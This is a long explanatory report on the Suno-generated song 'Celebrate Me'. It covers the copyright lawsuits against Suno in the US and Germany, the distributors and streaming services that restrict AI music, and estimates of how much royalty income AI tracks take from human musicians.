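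This idea, known as market dilution, could hurt Suno more than it hurt Meta, since Suno's songs appear on the same charts as the recordings it trained on. It is far from settled law. The National Law Review points out that Chhabria's remarks don't bind other judges, and that the Copyright Office itself called the theory "uncharted territory". (The office nevertheless favoured counting such harm.)

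### What the American judge has decided so far

Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV, who is hearing the record companies' case, has ruled on which claims can go ahead but has not ruled on fair use. On 18 August 2026, he let Universal and Sony add a claim that Suno illegally bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. US law bans bypassing a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted work. Suno argues that YouTube's measure controls copying, not access, because anyone can watch the videos for free. Saylor found the claim plausible but said he needed more facts about how the measure and the downloading tools work.

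The record companies could win on that claim even if training is fair use, because a court might still find that Suno broke the law in obtaining the recordings.

On the same day, Saylor refused to let the companies add 61,026 recordings to the 560 already in the case, because this would delay a decision on fair use. He noted that they could sue over the others separately, and in September they did, over 60,202 recordings. US law normally allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work, with the top of the range reserved for wilful infringement. The first case could cost Suno up to $84 million, and the second between about $45 million and $9 billion. Investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June.

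In the second case, the companies also accuse Suno of finding an indirect way to train version 6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026). Suno trained that version on licensed Warner music and its users' data, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). If the data included songs made with older versions, version 6 may have learned indirectly from the disputed recordings. "Celebrate Me" came out months before version 6, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

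Saylor also ruled on 20 August in a proposed class action by the country musician Tony Justice and other independent artists. He dismissed a claim under Tennessee consumer law but let most of the copyright claims proceed, according to MLex's *Suno narrows AI music claims in US* (2026). Suno had argued that the artists hadn't plausibly described any Suno songs that were "substantially similar" to theirs. Unlike the record companies, these artists object to the songs Suno produces as well as the training.

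A decision on fair use is still some way off. In March, the main motions on it were due by 8 January 2027. On 30 October, Saylor moved that deadline to 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). The same day, Suno asked for the second case to be paused until he had decided the first. No ruling on that request has come to light.

### The German ruling and the other lawsuits

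GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers in Germany, won the first known court ruling on whether Suno's training was lawful. On 31 July 2026, a Munich court largely upheld its claims over six compositions, including "Big in Japan". Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) explains that the case concerned the songs themselves, not recordings of them.

Suno argued that its model stores mathematical patterns and contains none of the original songs, according to the law firm CMS. The company also blamed GEMA's prompts for any resemblance in the output. But the court found that the model had memorised protected material. A model memorises a work when it learns the work closely enough to reproduce recognisable parts of it. A next-token model can do this if it gives very high probabilities to the exact continuation of a song in its training data.

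The court ruled that both the training in the United States and the songs generated in Germany infringed copyright. It also held Suno, not the user, responsible for the output, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*. Suno must disclose its revenue and pay damages that the court has yet to set. Suno disagreed with the ruling and said it might appeal.

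The German judges made findings under American copyright law. Lawyers quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *German court’s AI ruling ‘remarkable’* (2026) considered this unusual. Saylor doesn't have to follow those findings. The evidence also differs, because GEMA showed that Suno could produce recognisable versions of particular songs, while Universal and Sony have built their case on the training itself.

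The table shows the main cases and the latest known position in each.

| Who sued Suno | Court | Main complaint | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony, 2024 | Massachusetts | Training on 560 recordings, and bypassing YouTube's protection | Fair use undecided |
| Universal and Sony, 2026 | Massachusetts | 60,202 more recordings | Suno has asked for a pause |
| Tony Justice and other independent artists, 2025 | Massachusetts | Training and similar-sounding songs | Most copyright claims continue |
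| GEMA, 2025 | Munich | Training and output involving six compositions | GEMA won; not final |
| Koda, 2025 | Copenhagen | Use of Danish songs | Undecided in September |
| Jason Isbell and three other musicians, 2026 | Massachusetts | Use of musicians' names, voices and identities | No ruling known |
| SOCAN, 2026 | Federal Court of Canada | Songs on Suno that copy its members' work | No ruling known |
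| Reservoir, 2026 | Northern California | 1,050 compositions | No ruling known |

Koda and SOCAN are the Danish and Canadian counterparts of GEMA. Koda accuses Suno of using songs such as Aqua's "Barbie Girl". SOCAN's *Innovation Must Respect Human Creativity* pairs recordings of Suno songs with the originals, including Avril Lavigne's "Sk8er Boi". SOCAN's court claim lists 150 such outputs, which anyone could find on Suno's platform.

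Reservoir, a music publisher, sued Suno on 21 October, according to PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* that companies that own rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music had also sued by 8 November.

Other rights holders have made deals. BMG, a large German music company, licensed its recordings and songs to Suno in August and settled its complaints about past use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe*. Such deals don't show that the earlier training was illegal, because both sides may prefer a predictable income to years in court.

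### What would happen to "Celebrate Me" if Suno lost?

If a court ruled against Suno over training, the company would be liable for the copies it made while building its models, but the ruling would not by itself make "Celebrate Me" an infringing song. To win a case over it, a rights holder would have to show that the song copies a particular protected work, and nobody is known to have made that claim.

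Showing that the song infringes another recording would be especially hard. In the United States, a recording's copyright covers only the captured sounds, so a new recording can imitate an old one very closely without infringing it, though the composition may still be protected. Suno generates new sound, which may be why Universal and Sony have focused on training. They have said they aren't currently alleging that Suno's songs infringe, unless the evidence shows that those songs "recapture" parts of their recordings.

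A composition is easier to infringe than a recording, because copying a distinctive melody can be enough even if every sound is new. The maker of an AI song might do this without having heard the original. If that happened with "Celebrate Me", its maker and Myers Music could be sued for selling it. The Munich court's decision to hold Suno responsible might not help them, because that case was about generating songs, not selling them.

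They would also get little help from Suno. ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service* records that the terms in force since September limit the company's total liability to a user to $100 or six months of payments, whichever is greater. For someone on the $10 plan, the limit is $100.

A defeat could still affect existing songs indirectly. Shops and distributors might stop selling music from the disputed models to avoid lawsuits, even if no court had found anything wrong with a particular track. The court could also restrict Suno's use of those models, though the company had already said it would retire them when it launched the new ones. Neither outcome would take away a lyricist's copyright in words they wrote themselves.

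A victory for Suno wouldn't give anybody a copyright in a fully generated recording or excuse a song that copied an existing melody.

### The distributors that blocked Suno

On 30 April 2026, about two weeks after "Celebrate Me" reached number one, the French music company Believe announced that it was blocking new tracks made partly or wholly with unlicensed AI services. The policy also covered TuneCore, Believe's service for independent musicians. Musicians use distributors like these to get their songs into iTunes, Spotify and other services, so a block can keep a song off them without a court order.

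Denis Ladegaillerie, Believe's chief executive, called Suno and other such services "pirate studios". He described music from their existing models as "illegal", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks*. No court was known to have ruled by then on whether Suno's training was lawful. Anyone who distributes infringing content can be sued, as Ladegaillerie also warned, but a song doesn't necessarily infringe copyright just because the software that made it did.

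Believe also had a commercial interest in the policy. It announced licensing deals with two of Suno's competitors, ElevenLabs and Udio, at the same time. The block was therefore both a precaution against lawsuits and a way to put pressure on Suno.

The policy covered songs with human lyrics and even songs that used Suno for only some of the music. Ladegaillerie said Believe's detection software could identify the model behind a track and had become "99% reliable", though he didn't explain how the company measured this. The policy probably had a limited effect on AI music as a whole, because more than 75% of the AI tracks in the Sonic Intelligence Academy's sample came through another distributor, DistroKid.

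There is no sign that the block affected "Celebrate Me", which was already on sale. Its distributor isn't publicly known, and the song was still attracting attention in August.

On 8 September, Believe (2026) announced a partnership with Suno and agreed to distribute songs made with Suno's new, licensed model. In *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore*, Shulman (2026) credited "many candid conversations" for the change. By then, Suno had also introduced watermarks and download limits, which made it harder to flood streaming services with songs.

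Music Business Worldwide pointed out that the agreement doesn't cover tracks from Suno's older models. "Celebrate Me" almost certainly came from one of those models, so TuneCore would probably still reject the original recording. Its maker could generate a new version from the lyrics with the licensed model, but it might not sound like the song people bought. Running the old recording through Suno's remix features wouldn't help, because the September terms don't allow users to sell remixes.

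## Do songs like this take income from human musicians?

Songs like "Celebrate Me" probably take some income from human musicians, but the measurable amounts are still small. In figures published by Apple Music and Deezer, fully AI-generated tracks make up anywhere from less than 0.5% to 3% of plays, and most of those plays on Deezer may be fake. Work that streaming figures don't cover, such as singing on demos or writing background music, may be at greater risk, but the evidence is much weaker.

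### What the critics object to

Bette Midler called "Celebrate Me" a good song in her Instagram post of 21 August, but she also described it as "#culturalgenocide". Her main complaint was that the musicians whose recordings trained the software had received "zero compensation", according to FBC News' *AI-driven song sparks dispute between Midler and Gibson* (2026), a reprint of an Entertainment Weekly story. The singer Natasha Bedingfield replied that the song seemed to use a lot of Olivia Dean's voice, though she offered no evidence beyond the resemblance.

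Musicians' representatives had made a more detailed case in February, in an open letter titled "Say No to Suno". Its seven signatories included the heads of the Music Artist Coalition and the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance, as Music Business Worldwide's *Artist representatives launch ‘Say No To Suno’ campaign* reported. They accused Suno of taking music without permission and of flooding streaming services with songs that "dilute" musicians' royalties. They argued that cassettes, CDs and streaming all distributed existing recordings, whereas Suno's songs compete with the music it copied. On 3 June, a plane towed the letter's title over an investors' conference in California, according to The Trichordist's *As Suno Celebrated a $5.4 Billion Valuation, Artists Took Their Message Directly*.

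The signatories don't want to ban AI music. One of them, Ron Gubitz of the Music Artist Coalition, wants musicians to have a say in how AI companies get consent and pay for what they use, according to Michigan Public's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026).

The complaints about training and dilution concern different sources of money. Suno had reached $200 million in annual revenue by November 2025, mostly from people paying to make songs, and musicians whose work trained the software could reasonably want a share of that. Dilution concerns what listeners pay to streaming services. Licences could settle the complaint about training but not the one about dilution, because a song takes the same share of streaming royalties whether or not the model that made it is fully licensed.

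### What the defenders reply

The actor and singer Tyrese Gibson answered Midler in the comments on her post. He wrote that he knew the song was AI-generated but that it had inspired even him, and he asked which human was going to write a better one.

Another defence is that AI helps songwriters who can't sing or pay for a studio get their songs heard. IngaRose's Spotify biography, which FBC News quotes, makes this argument for Ingrid, describing Suno as "a creative tool" for recording the songs she writes. Without Suno, Ingrid would have needed a singer, musicians and somewhere to record them.

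The singer Kelly Clarkson accepts part of this argument. In *Kelly Clarkson Shares Her "Controversial" Opinion on AI in Music* (Gawley, 2026), she welcomes the chance for "people that maybe can't do certain things" to make music. But she doesn't think AI acts should compete with humans on the same chart, which she compared to letting robots into the Olympics.

Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, told the Guardian that technology helps "new people get discovered" and new genres develop. He also repeated a description of Suno as the Ozempic of the music industry, meaning that everybody uses it and nobody wants to admit it (Simpson, *We're the Ozempic of the music industry*). Shulman expects that the best musicians will still need 10,000 hours of practice, though perhaps in different skills.

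Suno and Universal disagree about whether AI songs should leave the app where people make them. Universal prefers a "walled garden", which keeps the songs inside the app. Michael Nash, its chief digital officer, argued that artists would otherwise have to compete on Spotify and Apple Music with songs derived from their own work. Suno's chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, attacked this approach in a February memo called "Open Studios, not walled gardens". If Suno had been a walled garden, Ingrid could still have used it to hear how her lyrics sounded, but she couldn't have sold "Celebrate Me" on iTunes.

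In *Bette Midler Accuses Millions of Americans of Committing “Cultural Genocide”*, the blogger Chris McKay (2026) called Midler a hypocrite because her own career rests on reworking other people's songs. This is a weak reply to a complaint about pay, because songwriters earn royalties when Midler records their songs.

The access argument is much better, but other musicians could still lose income. If Ingrid could never have afforded a singer, no singer lost work on this recording, but if she would otherwise have hired one, that singer lost a few hundred dollars. Either way, the finished song competes with other people's songs for listeners.

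### Where the money from one download goes

Apple keeps about 30% of the $1.29 that a buyer pays for "Celebrate Me" on iTunes and sends the rest to the song's distributor. Some distributors charge an annual fee and pass on everything they receive, while others keep a percentage. The distributor pays the label, which owes the songwriter a royalty that US regulators set at about 13 cents a download. The table uses typical rates because the song's contracts aren't public.

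| Who receives it | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Apple | 39 cents |
| Distributor | 0 to 14 cents |
| Songwriter | 13 cents |
| Owner of the recording | 64 to 77 cents |

On an ordinary record, the owner pays the singer, the producer, the other musicians and the studio out of its share. An IngaRose record has no singer to pay. If Ingrid also owns Myers Music, she could keep everything left after Apple and the distributor take their shares.

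The song sold an estimated 3,000 to 14,000 US downloads in its best week, which at the usual prices would have brought in about $1,400 to $12,600 after Apple's cut. This money didn't come from a shared pool, so a download costs another musician money only if the buyer would otherwise have bought that musician's song, or if the AI song takes a chart position that would have brought the musician publicity.

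### How plays share a royalty pool

Streaming works differently. A service puts a share of its income into a royalty pool and divides it according to plays:

payment per play = royalty pool ÷ total plays

Suppose a small service has a monthly pool of $1 million and 250 million monthly plays, all of human-made music, so each play earns 0.4 cents. Then AI-generated tracks get five million plays a month, while the pool stays the same. The effect depends on whether people play the AI tracks as well as their usual music or instead of it.

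| | Before | AI plays are extra | AI plays replace others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays of human music | 250 million | 250 million | 245 million |
| Plays of AI music | 0 | 5 million | 5 million |
| Payment per play | 0.400 cents | 0.392 cents | 0.400 cents |
| Total paid for human music | $1,000,000 | $980,392 | $980,000 |

Human musicians together lose about 2% whether the AI plays are extra or replace other plays, but different people bear the loss. If the AI plays are extra, everybody's payment per play falls, and a musician with a million plays gets $3,922 instead of $4,000. If they replace other plays, the payment per play doesn't change, and only the musicians who lost listeners earn less. In that case, a soul singer might lose much more to IngaRose than a metal band would.

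Real pools are calculated separately for different countries and subscriptions, and their size changes. Spotify paid the music industry $11 billion in 2025, 10% more than in 2024, according to AI Musicpreneur. Musicians' payments can therefore rise even while AI tracks take a growing share. But they would still be lower than without the AI tracks, unless those tracks persuaded more people to subscribe.

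"Celebrate Me" itself has taken very little income from any one musician. By late August, it had over 23 million Spotify streams, and IngaRose had 1.1 million monthly listeners, up from 942,000 in April. At $3 to $5 per thousand streams, a common estimate of what Spotify pays, the song would have earned about $69,000 to $115,000. That is probably several times what its best week of US downloads brought in.

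Over the same five months, Spotify would have paid out about $4.6 billion at its 2025 rate, and the song's share was roughly 0.002% of that. If all its plays added to total listening rather than replacing plays of other songs, a musician who would otherwise have earned $10,000 from Spotify in that time would have lost about 20 cents. Only a very large number of AI songs could cause a serious loss.

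### How much AI music do people play?

AI-generated songs exist in very large numbers. Deezer's figures, reported by Music Business Worldwide and Music In Africa, show that uploads have grown quickly.

| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of new tracks | Share of plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | not given | not given |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | up to 3% |
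| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1% to 3% |
| June 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1% to 3% |

In October, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) still put uploads at nearly 90,000 a day. Growth may have stalled over the summer, or Deezer may have repeated its June figure.

AI music's share of plays on Deezer at least doubled after November 2025, but people may not have been listening to it more. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* gives Deezer's estimate that up to 70% of those plays were fraudulent, and a few months later Deezer's estimate was up to 85%. If 70% and then 85% of the plays were fraudulent, genuine plays of AI music were about 0.15% of all plays in November and between 0.15% and 0.45% afterwards.

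Deezer doesn't pay for plays it identifies as fraudulent, so only the remaining plays of AI songs take money from its royalty pool. At those rates, human musicians lose between $15 and $46 of every $10,000. The loss could be higher, because "up to 85%" may be a peak rather than the usual share of fraudulent plays, and Deezer still pays for fake plays it doesn't detect. The "Say No to Suno" letter cites the 85% figure in its case against Suno, but those plays don't reduce musicians' income on Deezer. They would take more from musicians on a service that detected fewer of them.

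Apple Music's numbers are similar. Oliver Schusser, who runs the service, said in April that more than a third of the tracks it receives are "100% AI" but that these AI tracks get less than 0.5% of listening, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*. In May, Apple said AI music made up "significantly less than 1%" of plays. 9to5Mac reported that Apple also excluded about two billion manipulated streams of all kinds of music in 2025 and returned the royalties to its pool.

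The two largest services have been less open. Gustav Söderström of Spotify declined to say how much of its music is AI-generated, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify eyes AI derivatives as new revenue stream for artists*, and a YouTube executive has also declined. As a hypothetical example, if AI tracks had 0.5% of the paid plays on Spotify, they would have received about $55 million of the $11 billion it paid out in 2025, much less than Suno's $200 million in annual revenue. The musicians' claim for payment from AI companies may therefore be worth more than what they have lost through dilution so far.

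AI music does reach many people, though, not only a few enthusiasts. Deezer reported that among more than 53,000 people who joined the service in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. It also reported that 74% of streaming users in a survey thought they had none. One track among hundreds accounts for very little listening, and people who switch services may not be typical.

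### Forecasts and observed losses

The most quoted forecast comes from CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators. According to Wendel's summary, its 2024 study with the consultancy PMP Strategy put nearly 25% of creators' revenue, or as much as €4 billion, at risk by 2028. Revenue at risk won't necessarily be lost. CISAC also has an interest in drawing attention to such losses because its members would bear them, and Deezer took part in the study.

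Two years later, streaming figures alone give little support for a loss that large. To take a quarter of the royalty pool, AI tracks would need a quarter of all paid plays. Deezer's highest figure for their share is 3%, including fake plays, and it would have to grow about eightfold by 2028. That is possible, given how fast uploads grew, but more uploads don't automatically bring more listeners. The forecast could still prove right about other income, such as fees for music in films and advertisements, which play counts don't measure.

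Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's business with record companies, told the Financial Times that "low-effort" AI music was "pulling market share and money away from human artists", but that the financial impact so far was not significant (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*). His statement is the closest thing to direct evidence of lost income, though he gave no figures. Diab has seen YouTube's data and was defending a decision to cut payments for AI music, so he had little reason to play down the harm.

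Surveys mostly show how worried people are. In Deezer's 2026 survey of 9,000 members of the public, who don't know what musicians earn, 69% thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods. Neither Midler nor the February letter gave an example of a musician whose income had fallen by a measured amount.

A convincing study would follow the same musicians for several years and compare those whose work AI can easily replace with other musicians. It would need to count commissions that were cancelled or never offered, as well as royalties. A fall in musicians' earnings between 2023 and 2026 wouldn't be enough to show that AI was responsible, because advertising budgets, concert costs and streaming rules also changed in those years.

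### Which work is most exposed?

AI has a large cost advantage for music with a small audience. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a paper from Duke University, points out that an AI track can earn the same royalties as a human one at a fraction of the production cost. At 0.4 cents per play, a song that costs $1,000 to record needs 250,000 plays to break even, while a song made on a $10 Suno plan needs 2,500. Someone can therefore make money from thousands of AI songs that few people play, while a human band with the same number of plays per song would lose money on each one.

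In the Sonic Intelligence Academy's sample, people used AI far more often for singing and composing than for mixing and mastering. Singers and composers therefore seem more at risk of losing income than sound engineers. However, the sample doesn't measure lost jobs, because many of the people in it would never have hired anybody.

The ranking below is a judgement based on those facts and on who pays for each kind of work.

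| Work | Why AI could replace it | What protects musicians | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background music | Buyers choose it by mood and price, and listeners rarely know who made it | Some clients want a clear copyright, which AI music may lack | Highest |
| Singing on demos | The writer needs a good voice for a recording the public won't hear | A real singer can suggest changes | High |
| Session work on released songs | AI can supply the vocals or a missing instrument | An AI lead vocal now keeps a song off some charts | Medium |
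| Chart pop | AI songs can find large audiences | Fans follow real singers and pay to see them perform | Lowest for established stars |

"Celebrate Me" most clearly did without a demo singer, who records a song so that its lyricist can play it to singers and publishers who might buy it. Suno might even create some work for singers in this case, because the Instagram profile invited them to record the songs, but no recording by a human singer is known to have followed.

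Less famous performers are more at risk of losing income than the stars in the last row. The Velvet Sundown, an AI band that appeared in June 2025, had over 850,000 monthly Spotify listeners by that August, according to the Duke paper. A new human band competes for some of the same playlist spots but has to pay for rehearsals and recording.

### Services that refuse to pay

Several services now limit what AI-generated tracks can earn. On 29 June 2026, TIDAL announced that it would pay no royalties on music it identifies as "100% AI-generated", according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. The rule took effect on 15 July, and at first the tracks could stay on the service with an AI badge. In November, *AI-Generated Music* (Grace L., 2026) reported that TIDAL was banning fully AI-generated music.

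YouTube followed on 4 December. Fully AI-generated songs no longer earn a share of subscription revenue from YouTube Music and YouTube Premium, but they can still earn advertising money. Music executives had lobbied YouTube for months to make this change and pressed Spotify to do the same, according to Constantin.

| Service | Treatment of fully AI-generated music |
|---|---|
| TIDAL | No royalties since 15 July; a ban reported in November |
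| YouTube | No subscription royalties since December; advertising money continues |
| Deezer | Kept out of recommendations; no payment for fraudulent plays |
| Apple Music | Removed if most of a song's plays come from manipulation |
| Spotify | No known royalty exclusion |
| Bandcamp | Banned |

Bandcamp is a store where musicians sell music directly to fans, so its ban on AI-generated music covers downloads. But as the law firm CMS pointed out, the ban appears to rely on people reporting suspicious songs, and most listeners can't reliably recognise AI-generated music. iTunes has no known rule against paying for AI-generated songs.

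These exclusions probably do more to discourage mass uploading than to raise musicians' pay. If a service stops paying for tracks that receive 0.5% of its pool, a musician who earned $10,000 gets about $50 more. But someone who uploads 10,000 AI songs, hoping to earn a few dollars from each, no longer has a reason to do it.

As written, TIDAL's and YouTube's limits on payments for AI music should mostly not affect a songwriter like Ingrid. TIDAL defined "wholly AI-generated" as a track in which generative AI made every component, according to 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won’t Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music*. AfterDawn's *Tidal stops paying AI music creators* (2026) interpreted this to mean that even a small human contribution keeps a song eligible. YouTube's restriction also applies only to tracks generated entirely by AI, according to Boles's *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription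 payouts* (2026). If Ingrid wrote the lyrics, "Celebrate Me" appears to be eligible for payment under both rules, unless the services count only the sounds on the recording as components.

Detection software could still cost Ingrid the royalties. TIDAL relies on automatic detection, and YouTube combines its own technology with watermarks and what uploaders disclose. Software that examines only the audio would probably classify the song as fully AI-generated, and Ingrid would then have to prove who wrote the words, perhaps with dated drafts.

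An exemption for human lyrics would also be easy to abuse. Anybody who uploads AI songs in bulk could claim to have written the words, and a service would struggle to disprove it. TIDAL hopes to eventually extend its rule to songs that are "significantly" AI-generated, according to AfterDawn. That would close the loophole but probably also end TIDAL royalties for songwriters who write all their own lyrics and use Suno because they can't sing.
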